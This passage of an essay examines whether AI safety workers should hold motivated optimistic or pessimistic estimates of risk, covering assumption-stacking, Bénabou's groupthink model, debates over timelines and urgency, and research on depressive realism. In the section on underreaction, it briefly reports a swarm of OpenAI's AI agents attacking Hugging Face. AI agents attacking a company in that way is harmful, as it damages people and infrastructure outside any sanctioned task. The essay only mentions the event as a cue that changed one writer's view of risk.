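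P(C) × (advantage if C is true) + P(not C) × (advantage if C is false).

If nothing anyone does makes a difference when an assumption, C, is false, a safety worker can plan as if C were true. But suppose C has an even chance of being true, and a scheme is 10 percentage points better than the ordinary plan if C is true and 12 points worse if C is false. The scheme's average advantage is then 5 minus 6, or −1 percentage point, so he should choose the ordinary plan. If he considers only the world where C is true, he will choose the scheme.

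Yudkowsky expects the second part to be negative in practice. He thinks people who dismiss objections because "we're all doomed anyways" tend to produce harmful schemes, which also take money and talent from better work. He adds that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they would be doomed if it were true and assume it away too, usually without keeping count of their assumptions.

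The policy analyst could easily plan a campaign for a testing rule by assuming that companies will accept it, that governments will enforce it, that the tests will catch dangerous models, and that there are five years left to set it all up. If each assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 6 percent. A plan that has an 80 percent chance of success if they are all true, and none otherwise, has a 5 percent chance overall. A dull plan that had a 10 percent chance without relying on any of these assumptions would be better, but he might never consider it because he has got used to thinking that his own plan has an 80 percent chance.

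The figure of 1 in 16 holds only if the assumptions are independent. Companies may be more willing to accept a rule when governments are ready to enforce it, which would make the assumptions hold together more often. In the extreme case, they would all be true or all be false, and the plan would fit half of all possible worlds. The assumptions could also conflict. If only companies that expect the tests to miss things accept the rule, the plan may fit almost no worlds.

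Yudkowsky's other reason is that if his pessimism is wrong, he expects it to be wrong in a way nobody has foreseen. The people who could use such a surprise would be those who had kept track of the real situation and were ready to act. Someone who had spent years preparing for one particular piece of luck would probably be unprepared for a different one.

He also claims that a plan that seems to have a 40 percent chance in theory will have none in practice, because AI is unprecedented and nobody can fully test a plan beforehand. A safety worker who finds alignment more tractable can reject this forecast of its difficulty and still accept what he says about piling up assumptions.

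*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is the most direct reply to talk of dying with dignity, which it calls "demotivating and depressing". It accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise the log odds of survival. An "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. A player who will lose unless she draws the ace should play as if it were coming, but she doesn't have to believe that it is.

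Planning for the winnable worlds is sound as long as she remembers that difference. The ace is a working assumption, and she needs to label it as one. The analyst could write at the top of his plan that it assumes the companies will accept the rule, at 50 percent. When he adds an assumption, he would write that down too, multiply the chances (or adjust them if the assumptions are linked), and ask whether the worlds he is ignoring are really lost. If the product fell to 6 percent, he could reconsider the dull plan. Clifford could hardly object, since the analyst would be acting on a probability without believing more than his evidence allowed.

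Outs, the remaining ways to win, are easier to count in a card game than in AI policy because the player knows the deck and can be sure she has found them all. The analyst can list only the outs he has thought of, and a drastic move to pursue one could ruin several he hasn't noticed. Stating a plan's assumptions doesn't solve that problem, but it at least lets his colleagues challenge them.

None of this is a reason to avoid projects that will probably fail. The researcher's method has a 30 percent chance of working in the world as she believes it to be, without assuming any problems away. A project with a 70 percent chance of success if future AI systems closely resemble today's might look safer but be worth less, because they may not.

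### Colleagues who rely on the estimate

In the same post Yudkowsky considers lying to keep everybody calm. He objects that if good people lied, others could learn nothing from what they said, and good people would lose the ability to coordinate. A sincere motivated estimate has a similar effect on a colleague who relies on it, even though it is not a lie.

Groups often pool estimates because averaging cancels mistakes. If 25 people estimate the chance that a method will work, and each is typically off by 10 points, some too high and some too low, their average will typically be off by only 2 points, as long as their errors are independent. But if all 25 also add 10 points to keep their spirits up, the average will be about 10 points too high, and asking another hundred people with the same habit would not correct it.

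A funder who knew that the researcher always added 30 points could subtract them, but usually he can't know. Suppose half of all stated estimates of 60 percent are honest and the other half are really 30. The funder then has to treat every stated 60 as 45, and he will choose a project that he knows has a 50 percent chance over any project with a stated 60. That is a mistake whenever the 60 was honest, so researchers who inflate their estimates make it harder for candid colleagues to get funding.

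The error can also come back to the researcher who started it. A colleague who would have said 30 percent hears her estimate of 60 and moves to 45. When she later hears his 45, she takes it for an independent opinion and feels reassured.

She could avoid all this by giving other people her unbiased estimate, but only if she still knew it. A more ambitious reply is that her colleagues may gain from the bias. If hope makes each member of a team work harder, and everyone benefits from everyone else's work, a slightly deluded team might outperform a realistic one.

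### When denial spreads through a group

In Bénabou's model in *Groupthink*, the members of a group share a project and all see the same news about whether it is sound. Each can face bad news or put it out of mind, and then decides whether to work. They feel hope or dread while they wait for the result.

Suppose that when everyone works, each member of a project gains 10 if the project is sound and loses 10 if it is misguided. A fifth of a member's gain or loss comes from her own work and the rest from other people's. The effort of working subtracts 1 from her payoff. Beforehand, good news is 80 percent likely. Her hope or dread counts a quarter as much as the result she expects. The table shows how one member fares after bad news.

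| What the others do | She faces the news and stops | She denies the news and works |
|---|---|---|
| Face the news and stop | 0 | −0.5 |
| Deny the news and work | −10 | −9.5 |

When the others stop, the truth is easy to live with because the project will do no more harm. Denying it would take 1 of effort and do her 2 of damage in exchange for 2.5 of hope, leaving her 0.5 worse off. When the others carry on, they do her 8 of damage whatever she does, and knowing about it adds 2 of dread. Denial still takes the same effort and does the same extra damage, but it replaces the dread with hope. The hope is worth only 1.5 in this case, since someone who habitually denies bad news can't fully trust her own optimism, but denial still leaves her 0.5 better off than accepting the truth.

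Each member therefore does best by copying the others, and the group can settle into either habit. Averaged over good and bad news, a project is worth 9.2 to each member of the realistic group and 6.5 to each member of the group in denial. Denial spreads because other people's denial makes the truth worse to face, a mechanism Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". It does not depend on conformity or on deferring to better-informed people, because everyone has seen the same news.

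The result changes if the less promising project is still worth doing. Suppose that after bad news each member would gain 2, instead of losing 10, if everyone worked. A realistic member would stop, because her own work accounts for only 0.4 of that gain, less than the 1 she loses by working. If they all ignored the bad news and kept working, each would gain 2 and lose 1. Bénabou calls this group morale, and it is the best case for keeping a team's hopes up. Denial also spreads less easily here, because colleagues who carry on are now doing her good, which makes the truth easier to face.

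Shared optimism could help some safety projects and harm others. If a team's method has turned out less promising than its members hoped but nobody has a better idea, a little shared optimism could keep them from leaving one by one. But Bénabou measures a project's value against what the group could otherwise be doing, so carrying on is a loss if another team has a better method and needs people. The loss could be very large if the optimistic team's job is to certify that models are safe to release.

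The model predicts more denial where people's fates are closely tied and they have no easy way out. Bénabou mentions the employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, whose pension portfolios averaged 58 percent company stock. Most never sold, though they could have at nearly any time. He also mentions global warming, which no individual has much power to affect. An AI catastrophe is similar, since a safety worker couldn't escape it by leaving her employer. If she thinks the AI companies are ignoring warnings, their behaviour makes the outlook worse and gives her a stronger motive to deny the danger herself.

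Managers also tend to influence how employees deal with bad news much more than employees influence managers. This is because a manager who ignores bad news can cause an employee to lose her job, while an overoptimistic employee does the manager little harm. On this reasoning, the head of a safety team would need a better excuse for a motivated estimate than a junior researcher would.

It is unclear how well the model describes real organisations. When Bénabou wrote, no one had formally studied motivated beliefs across a firm or market, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries, including those into NASA's two shuttle disasters. The most telling comparison comes from the housing bubble before 2008. Managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who followed other industries, and they were slower to sell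 as prices fell. They seem to have believed in what they were selling, but that belief could have come from their own denial, a colleague's enthusiasm or simple error.

### Hopeful company

Clifford would have strongly objected to the advice in *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* to spend time with hopeful people and hear less hopeless talk. He thought that someone who purposely avoids people who question his belief is living "one long sin against mankind".

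The advice can distort an estimate. Suppose the researcher has ten colleagues, and five put her method's chance of success at 20 percent and five at 50. Their average is 35. If she asks the first five not to discuss it, the average of what she hears is 50. She can correct for that at first, because she remembers what the quiet ones think. But if one of them finds a flaw in her method a month later and keeps it to himself because she asked him to, she won't know to correct for it.

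On the other hand, gloomy talk is often repetitive. If a friend tells a safety worker every evening that the work is pointless, only the first time could give her new evidence. If she grows a little more pessimistic each time, she is counting the same evidence repeatedly, and asking him to stop would make her more accurate as well as more cheerful.

A safety worker who asks a friend not to tell her how hopeless he feels this month should still ask him to tell her at once if an experiment fails. This is harder for a whole team, because once hopeful talk is the custom, the person with bad results will be unwelcome. In Bénabou's model, a group that strongly values hope may refuse to listen to him, even though its members would have been better off agreeing beforehand to listen. Bénabou suggests protecting whistle-blowers and appointing devil's advocates. A safety team could do something smaller,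 such as having one member write up the week's failed experiments every Friday and letting colleagues who can't face the list that day read it on Monday.

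## Can the need for urgency justify a darker estimate?

The policy analyst gives an AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance and suspects that he would work faster if he believed the chance was 40 percent. He has an argument that the hopeful researcher lacks. People tend to do too little about slow or unfamiliar dangers, and if he is one of them, an exaggerated estimate might raise his effort to the level the real danger warrants.

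### Correcting for underreaction

Suppose that a 20 percent chance of catastrophe warrants 40 hours of work a week, but the analyst responds to every risk as though it were half as large as he believes. If he correctly believes the chance is 20 percent, he works 20 hours. If he believed it was 40 percent, his two errors would cancel out and he would work 40 hours, like someone with accurate beliefs and a normal response to danger.

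Some people in AI safety report a gap between what they believe and how they respond. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is a first-person account of one. The writer had followed the subject for years and found one of Yudkowsky's 2022 essays intellectually convincing, but the danger didn't feel real, and at first the writer did little about it. Even after becoming more involved in AI safety, the writer privately doubted that AI could cause extinction within a few years. That changed when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, describes something similar in the discussion of her post *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). She thinks honest beliefs often fail to reach the part of a person that wants and fears things. A friend of hers interviewed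 people about sex and concluded that some of them know contraception prevents pregnancy but don't feel that it does.

A higher number might not close such a gap. The writer had already accepted a frightening conclusion in words but remained sceptical "deep down" until an event changed that. If the analyst tells himself the risk is 40 percent, the new figure may affect him as little as the old one did.

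People can also fail to act for reasons unrelated to their estimates. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* discusses experiments in which students faced signs of a fire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people in groups hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm gets them moving by making it acceptable to react, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. If he is right, the analyst may need colleagues who take the danger seriously more than a darker estimate, and most safety workers already have such colleagues.

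Even if the 40 percent figure did move him, he would also use it to calculate which policy to back. His feelings may halve a risk, but the calculation would use the full 40 percent, so his answer would be for a world twice as dangerous as the one he has evidence for.

Enormous stakes don't justify exaggerating the risk either. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, so it is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. Someone who decides by this calculation will take the precaution whether they put the chance at 20 percent or 40 percent. Exaggerating changes the decision only when the true chance is below 1 percent, and then the precaution isn't worth taking. The calculation already includes the stakes as the $100 loss, so raising the probability because of them counts them twice.

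### Taylor on short timelines

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, argued in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) that social and political pressures were pushing forecasts of advanced AI towards earlier dates. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. She thought the distortion was mostly motivated reasoning that people hid from themselves, with little conscious lying.

Her main example of such a pressure is funding. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. In the 1980s a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers caused alarm in the United States. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues may have overstated the threat to get more money from the US government. Taylor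 also objected that an AI organisation expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, so outsiders could not check them.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Another commenter suggested that researchers who remembered earlier booms and the funding collapses that followed might treat distant dates as the respectable view because they were afraid of losing credibility again. The commenter's list of prominent people who thought AGI was far away included Geoffrey Hinton, who by 2026 thought AI might kill everyone within a decade.

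AI progress since 2019 favours Taylor's critics. She wrote that she would have published a very different post, or none, if she had seen merit in the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon, and she drew on critics who said deep learning could not reason. Companies have since built models that work through problems in many steps. A commenter who was sceptical in 2019 said six years later that the people promoting AI had been right that it was underrated, whatever their incentives. Taylor's 20-year period does not end until 2039, but forecasts of AGI arriving soon look much better now than they did to her.

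She may still have been right about the incentives. A fundraiser can have a strong motive to exaggerate and yet give a date that turns out to be too late. Evidence of a motive is therefore a reason to check a forecast, but it isn't enough to determine which way to correct the forecast, or by how much.

### Valentine's date for reconsidering

Valentine, who helped build the Center for Applied Rationality, suggested in the November 2022 LessWrong post "Here's the exit" that for some readers the fear of AI works like an addiction, keeping them in a state of alarm that distracts them from some older pain. He advised them to get "sober".

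Many readers recognised themselves, but others said they expected AI to wipe out humanity and felt nothing like the panic Valentine described. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions but objected to the idea that people must choose between quitting and staying addicted, saying that almost all good work has come from people still sorting out their emotions. Another objection was that Valentine's diagnosis would fit anybody who cared strongly about anything. A person can also be afraid for a bad reason and still be right about the danger.

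Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) is more careful. He accepts that AI poses a real problem, but compares the way people talk about it to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He also thinks the community has tried to frighten people into action for about two decades. He writes that this makes sense in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, everyone ends up in the same danger and exhausted as well. He proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

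Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was a bad test. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would not contradict them. Another commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that superintelligent AI was further off, but not that it would be safe when it came. A third said that people should save their hardest effort for when the danger is close, rather than sprint now and relax in 2028.

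Valentine also asked whether *AI 2027* gave a date its writers believed or one close enough to scare readers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline was that short. By the time of the discussion, his 50 percent date had moved about a year later, to the end of 2028, and he said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen. In November 2026 his group brought its dates forward again, citing METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. His forecasts thus moved in both directions, whereas fear would be expected to bring them steadily closer. The latest change also shortened his timelines, although he had found it comforting when they lengthened.

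The events of 2026 make it unlikely that January 2028 will feel like mid-2025. Valentine could reply that he expected things to seem more and more dire whether or not they were, so a general sense of dread proves nothing. But the attack on Hugging Face really happened, and METR's estimate concerns the pace of development, which people can measure regardless of how they feel. Both are much better evidence of rising danger than the mood on a forum.

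They don't settle whether fear has also inflated people's estimates. One commenter suggested checking whether safety workers spend more time on emotionally gripping subjects than the subjects' practical importance warrants. The commenter thought timelines were more gripping than useful, and that the reverse was true of interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. From many such comparisons, the commenter guessed that Valentine's description fits most people in AI safety but not the sizeable group who approach it strategically. That is one person's impression, but somebody could test it by comparing how often people discuss each subject with how often it changes a decision.

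### What keeps an alarming estimate alive

A frightening belief can be rewarding. Luisa Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she felt a high when she first became convinced of existential risks, as if she had learned something important that few people were taking seriously. Spencer Greenberg replied that special knowledge about the fate of the world is an incredibly attractive idea. It can give someone's life meaning and connect them to other people who share it. If the analyst cut his estimate from 20 percent to 2, he might lose some of that meaning and connection along with his worry.

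Status can have a similar effect. Greenberg said that people in a community that values doing good may come to think working the hardest will win them admiration, and push themselves past the point where anyone admires it. Rodriguez admitted that she wants her manager to see her as a good student. Neither of them said that this raises anyone's estimate of the risk. But someone who has given up her weekends for a cause has a reason to keep believing it is urgent, because otherwise she gave them up for nothing.

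Alarm may also lead to more alarm. Greenberg described hypervigilance as a state that prepares a person for drastic action, and said that constantly checking stressful news can keep the brain from becoming more comfortable with a threat. Someone who checks the news for signs of disaster every hour will find more of them than someone who checks weekly, and may mistake the extra reports for extra danger. When Rodriguez asked how much anxiety would be proportionate to problems this large, Greenberg questioned what purpose the anxiety served. Olympic athletes rest even if they care only about winning, because constant strain would make them slower.

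Emergencies also make decisions easier. A later review of Salamon's post describes being drawn to situations where every move is forced, such as a fire, because they involve no awkwardness or uncertainty and no need to take responsibility for everything else. An analyst who believes he has two years left doesn't have to decide whether to retrain, or whether the work he is good at still matters.

Some of the attraction of short deadlines may predate current AI. *Varieties of doom* describes LessWrong as part of an age-old quest to defeat death, with time as the enemy, and a community with that outlook may find short deadlines natural. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she writes that people keep discussing dates because it feels like a game and they want to have the right answer.

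Ideas can also become more alarming as they spread, even if nobody wants them to. *Suppose that what’s going on is, lots of very smart people*, a discussion of Valentine's post, includes the suggestion that predictions of doom or salvation spread easily because the stakes are so high, and that people then overestimate their probability. Salamon adds that hurried people pass on arguments they haven't examined. She recommends treating calls for urgent action as warily as requests for money, but stresses that any particular emergency may still be real.

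This is a problem for the analyst's plan to cancel one error with another, which works only if he exaggerates by the right amount, a factor of two in the example. The attractions of special knowledge, status and a good story have no connection with how much he underreacts. As one commenter on Valentine's post put it, any bias from an idea's ability to spread is unlikely to be even the right order of magnitude.

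### What a false deadline does to plans

A darker estimate can do the most harm when a safety worker is choosing between long and short projects. Suppose a researcher can start one of two projects. The first takes five years and is worth 20 if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) has not arrived by then, and nothing if it has. The second takes one year and is worth 10 either way. This comparison leaves out, for now, what she would do in the four years after the short project.

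| Chance that transformative AI arrives within five years | Value of the five-year project | Value of the one-year project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 10 | Five-year |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 70% | 6 | 10 | One-year |

If the true chance is 25 percent but she has convinced herself it is 70, she chooses the short project and loses 5. The alarm might make her work harder, but she would have to get 50 percent more out of the short project to make up for choosing it. A smaller exaggeration, from 25 to 40 percent, would do no harm here because she would still choose the long project. But she can't rely on that, since the next pair of projects may have a different break-even point.

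Whatever she could do in the other four years counts in favour of the short project. If that work would add more than 5, the short project is better even at 25 percent. She can find out by estimating what the later work would be worth. A false deadline would only make that estimate less accurate, because it would also make those four years look less likely to matter.

Salamon's post applies similar reasoning to a person's health and friendships. Someone with five hours to deal with an emergency may do well to skip sleep, which she calls borrowing from the future, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. How much to borrow also depends on how well the person knows what to do. If paying the mortgage will certainly save someone's home, working long hours at a mind-numbing job can make sense. If nobody knows what will help, general abilities such as curiosity, scientific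 knowledge and the habit of finishing projects are more likely to be useful than anything gained by sacrificing them.

In 2022 Salamon thought the period of greatest risk might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. She opposed burnout more because people understood so little about how to make AI safe than because of her views on timing. Faster progress since then strengthens the case for working harder now at the expense of later work, since there may be less time left for that later work. But it weakens her main argument only for workers who now know what needs doing. A tester who has to finish a well-understood evaluation before a release might reasonably work late for two weeks, but a researcher looking for a new approach to alignment is still in the situation she described.

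The strongest reply to her came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. He tentatively suggested that a high rate of burnout might be worth accepting. Some people are good enough to hire only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week. It could be right for them to try working that way and leave the field if they can't keep it up, especially if many more people will soon be available to replace them.

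Whether this is a good bet depends on how long the work will matter. Assume a person works 50 weeks a year and every hour is equally useful. If she works 60 hours a week for two years and then quits, she puts in 6,000 hours. At 35 hours a week, she would put in 5,250 hours over three years and 8,750 over five. Burning out gives more hours if the work matters for only three years, and fewer if it matters for four or more. If she shortened her estimate of how long the work will matter to feel more urgency, she would distort the estimate she needs to decide whether to risk her health.

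Salamon answered that she would agree with Shlegeris if one engineering project accounted for most of what mattered and a person's contribution to it lasted only a year or two. She had once made a similar bet. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, and could cut corners in the meantime, because after that she would be a negligible part of the AI safety effort. Thirteen years later she still thought she was making a real contribution. Around 2016 she put off trying to have a child, partly because she expected AI soon, and she connects that decision with a long period of dull depression in which she found it hard to care about anything. She may have formed both expectations honestly, but her experience illustrates how much a predicted date can affect a person's life, and why it would be reckless to make that date earlier for the sake of motivation.

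### Is fear a better bet than hope?

The arguments for the two biases have the same structure. The hopeful researcher wants to exaggerate to cancel her present bias, the analyst wants to do so to cancel his underreaction, and both need to exaggerate by about the right amount. The project example doesn't favour either of them. If the true chance of early arrival were 70 percent and a hopeful worker believed it was 25, she would choose the five-year project and get 6 instead of 10. She would lose 4, compared with the pessimist's loss of 5.

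The evidence that a biased estimate makes people work harder is weaker for fear than for hope. Encouragement made people search longer for Waldo, but a gloomy message about the climate made people try less hard.

A dark estimate of when AI will arrive also affects more decisions than the researcher's optimism about her own method does. Her optimism can mislead her about whether to keep working on the method or join another project, but a false deadline affects nearly everything she plans, including whether to learn new mathematics, train a student or save for retirement.

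It is also harder to correct, because new experiments test the researcher's optimism every month, while the analyst may wait years for anything to test his p(doom). Even then, he can explain away a failed forecast. Valentine pointed out that if the events in *AI 2027* didn't happen, people could say that the warning had prevented them. Because that would sometimes be true, people could also use it as an excuse when it wasn't.

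Pessimism has an advantage in jobs where a false alarm does little harm. If a tester overestimates the chance that a model is dangerous, she may delay its release by a week, but if she underestimates it, she may approve a model that hurts people. She could instead keep her estimate accurate and require stronger evidence of safety before approving any model. An accurate estimate would also help her avoid spending that week on a harmless model while a dangerous one waits. Outside such jobs, the case for a pessimistic bias is weaker than the case for an optimistic one.

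### Urgency without exaggeration

A safety worker who puts the risk at 20 percent can have good reason to hurry. Owen Cotton-Barratt's paper "Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time", which a commenter cited in reply to Taylor, argues for giving extra weight to the possibility that AI comes soon. If it does, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work will count for more.

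Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI arrives early. A month spent preparing for early arrival is worth 5 if it happens and nothing otherwise, while a month spent preparing for late arrival is worth 1 if AI comes late and nothing otherwise. The expected values are 1.25 and 0.75, so she should prepare for early arrival even though she thinks it unlikely. Taylor answered that people should estimate the probability of each outcome before deciding how to weight the outcomes. If the researcher raises her estimate from 25 to 70 percent because early arrival matters more, then gives it extra weight for the same reason, she will prepare for almost nothing else.

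Elmore thinks people can feel urgency without following every change in the forecasts. She argues that a plan so fragile that each small update matters is probably not worth working on. This argument fits her own campaign for a pause better than it fits a researcher's choice between a one-year and a five-year project, where the date matters. Even that researcher can ignore a change from 25 to 30 percent, because she would still choose the five-year project.

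Another commenter on Taylor's post measured urgency by the time available minus the time a task will take. Bread due in an hour may be urgent because the oven must go on now, while coffee due in 15 minutes can wait if it takes only 10 to brew. By the same measure, the analyst has one year to spare if his testing rule will take six years to become law and he expects dangerous models in seven. A briefing that takes a week and is due in two years can wait, even if its subject is frightening.

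He can check whether his sense of urgency depends on a motivated estimate by asking what he would do differently if his p(doom) went back to 20 percent. If a government consultation on testing closes in three weeks and his response will take two to write, he should start this week whether his estimate is 20 percent or higher.

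## Are gloomy people more accurate?

A safety worker who feels low may think she sees the danger more clearly than her cheerful colleagues do, while they may attribute her forecasts to her mood. Since 1979, psychologists have studied *depressive realism*, the hypothesis that mildly depressed people judge some matters more accurately than people who aren't depressed. If it held for AI risk, gloomy people's estimates would deserve extra weight, and cheering up a safety team could make its forecasts worse.

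### The button and the green light

In four experiments, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and a green light. In each round, a student chose whether to press the button and then saw whether the light came on. After many rounds, the student rated their control over the light from 0 to 100. The participants were 144 students whose questionnaire answers indicated depression and 144 others, according to *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a LessWrong review of the research.

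Alloy and Abramson could check the ratings for accuracy because they had set the true amount of control, which is the chance that the light comes on after a press minus the chance that it comes on without one. If the light comes on 75 percent of the time after a press and 25 percent of the time without one, the student's control is 50 points. If it comes on 75 percent of the time either way, she has no control, even though most of her presses seem to work.

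Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser* recounts that the experiments were testing "helplessness theory", which predicted that depressed people would underestimate their influence. Instead, the depressed students judged their control over a light fairly accurately in all four experiments. The other students were accurate in some conditions, but they claimed control they didn't have when the light came on often or when they wanted it to come on. They also underestimated control they did have when they disliked the result.

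*Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* reports a later version of the task. When participants had no control, those with few symptoms of depression rated their control at 14.9 on average, and those with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

### Looking accurate when there is no control

A person who always thinks she has little control will be right whenever she has none. Suppose a gloomy student rates her control 20 points too low, but can't go below zero, and a cheerful student rates hers 20 points too high. If neither has any control, the gloomy student correctly answers 0 and the cheerful one answers 20. If both have 50 points of control, they answer 30 and 70 and are equally wrong. A psychologist who tested them only on a light that nobody could control would think the gloomy student was the better judge.

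*Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports that psychiatric patients with major depression underestimated their control when they had some. When they had none, they were less likely than other people to overestimate it, but largely because they thought they had been rewarded less often.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the depressed students of 1979 also did well when the button worked. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, suggest that depressed people get better information because they press less. In their task, students tried to make a flash reappear quickly by pressing a key. The flash reappeared quickly in 38 of 50 rounds, whatever they did. Someone who pressed in 45 rounds would typically see about 34 successes after a press, with only five rounds without a press for comparison. Someone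 who pressed in 25 rounds would see about 19 successes with a press and 19 without, and could easily notice that pressing made no difference.

Among 49 students, those with more symptoms of depression pressed less often and tended to rate their control lower. Once Blanco and his colleagues accounted for how often each student pressed, symptoms barely predicted the ratings. In a second study, they used instructions to change how often people pressed, and mood no longer predicted the ratings.

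A cheerful researcher can get the same advantage by sometimes not pressing the button. For example, to find out whether her method detects deception, she can run the same tests without the method and compare the results.

### What later studies found

In a 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies with 7,305 participants, Michael Moore and David Fresco found a very small overall depressive realism effect (*d* = 0.07). Even the depressed participants were too positive on average, by 0.14, compared with 0.29 for everyone else. The effect was larger in studies that had no objective standard of accuracy (0.15) than in studies that had one (0.03). Without one, a psychologist might compare someone's view of her own social skills with an observer's view, and the observer could be wrong. Studies that measured depression by questionnaire were also more likely to find the effect than those that used structured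 interviews.

Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues ran a preregistered repeat of the light experiment in 2022 with 246 online workers and 134 students. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes three conditions: no control over a light that came on a quarter of the time, no control over one that came on three-quarters of the time, and some control. Among the students, symptoms of depression had little effect on how much control people thought they had. In the online group, people with more symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result, though Dev and colleagues thought anxiety might explain this. Depression didn't affect how well people estimated their own scores on an intelligence test.

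The largest and most recent review, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), combined 151 samples totaling 33,043 participants and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall (*g* = 0.09, on nearly the same scale as *d*). If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen non-depressed person would be more accurate than a randomly chosen depressed person about 52.5 percent of the time, so mood would be almost no help in choosing a forecaster.

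Results varied between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. Yeung and colleagues found that depressed people were more likely to have the advantage when a task was complex, was about themselves, or involved judging control. They were more likely to do worse when depression was severe, when the task was simple or not about themselves, or when they had to interpret ambiguous social information.

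On that evidence, a mildly gloomy researcher might judge the prospects of her own method slightly better than a cheerful one, because the question is complex and partly about her own influence. The policy analyst's p(doom) is also complex, but it isn't about him, and it depends on guessing what executives and ministers will do. Yeung and colleagues found that low mood tends to make people worse at reading others. None of the tasks involved AI risk, so this is only a guess about which way mood might push each estimate.

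In the Asia Research News press release *Lingnan University joint study*, Hodar Lam, one of the meta-analysis's authors, gives more weight to the benefits. He advises against telling distressed people to "think positively or rationally", because they may be right. A manager can apply this advice by checking a worried employee's reasons before offering comfort.

### Are cheerful people too optimistic?

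Gloom can improve accuracy only where people are otherwise too hopeful, so depressive realism depends partly on how common excessive optimism is. In an influential 2011 study, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, then told them the average person's chance and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. In a later study by some of the same researchers, depressed patients didn't show this difference.

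Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that the method could make rational people look optimistic. Suppose a careful driver thinks the average person has a 40 percent chance of an accident and, with good reason, puts her own odds at half the average, which makes her chance 25 percent. She then learns that the average is only 30 percent, so she correctly lowers her estimate to about 18 percent. But 30 is higher than her original 25, so an experimenter who compares those two numbers will record that she heard bad news and became more optimistic.

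A driver with above-average risk could produce the opposite mistake. The mistakes may not cancel out, because when a few people face a very high risk of some misfortune, most people's risk really is below average.

Asking people what they think the average is would prevent this error but leave another. Suppose two people each put their own odds at half the average, and both learn that the average is 40 percent. The first had thought it was 60 percent and the second 20, so they were equally wrong. The first gets good news and should lower her own chance from 43 to 25 percent, a change of 18 points, while the second gets bad news and should raise hers from 11 to 25, a change of only 14. If they do, both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, but as a pair they look biased towards good news.

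Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, analysed them in several ways and found no evidence of optimistic updating, the tendency to respond more to good news than to bad. Sharot and a colleague replied in 2017 with further tests in which the bias remained. Even if Shah and colleagues are entirely right, people could still be too optimistic for some other reason.

Comparing predictions with what later happens avoids some of these problems. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues asked 372 adults how likely each of 40 everyday events was to happen to them in the next month. They repeated the survey one and two months later and asked which events had occurred. People with few symptoms of depression overestimated how often good things would happen, and people with many symptoms underestimated it. The researchers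 chose people from the two extremes, so those in between may have been more accurate than either group.

The gloomy participants raised their expectations after something good happened, but often lowered them again a month later. When they changed their expectations about bad events, the change tended to last. A safety worker with the same habit would stop counting an encouraging result within a month but keep counting a discouraging one, so her estimate would grow more pessimistic even if the news was evenly mixed.

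### Football and company earnings

Forecasting a public event is more like estimating p(doom) than rating a button is. Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013), in *Depression and forecast accuracy*, asked people for probabilities before and during the 2010 football World Cup. More depressed forecasters were less accurate both times, mainly because they strayed further from base rates, meaning how often such results normally occur. The problem was worst for events with low base rates.

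That seems to count against gloomy forecasters of human extinction, which most people consider unlikely. But football forecasters can look up how often weak teams win, whereas nobody has a base rate for extinction by AI. Gloomy forecasters could still neglect related base rates, such as how often past warnings of catastrophe came true, though people disagree about whether those warnings are comparable.

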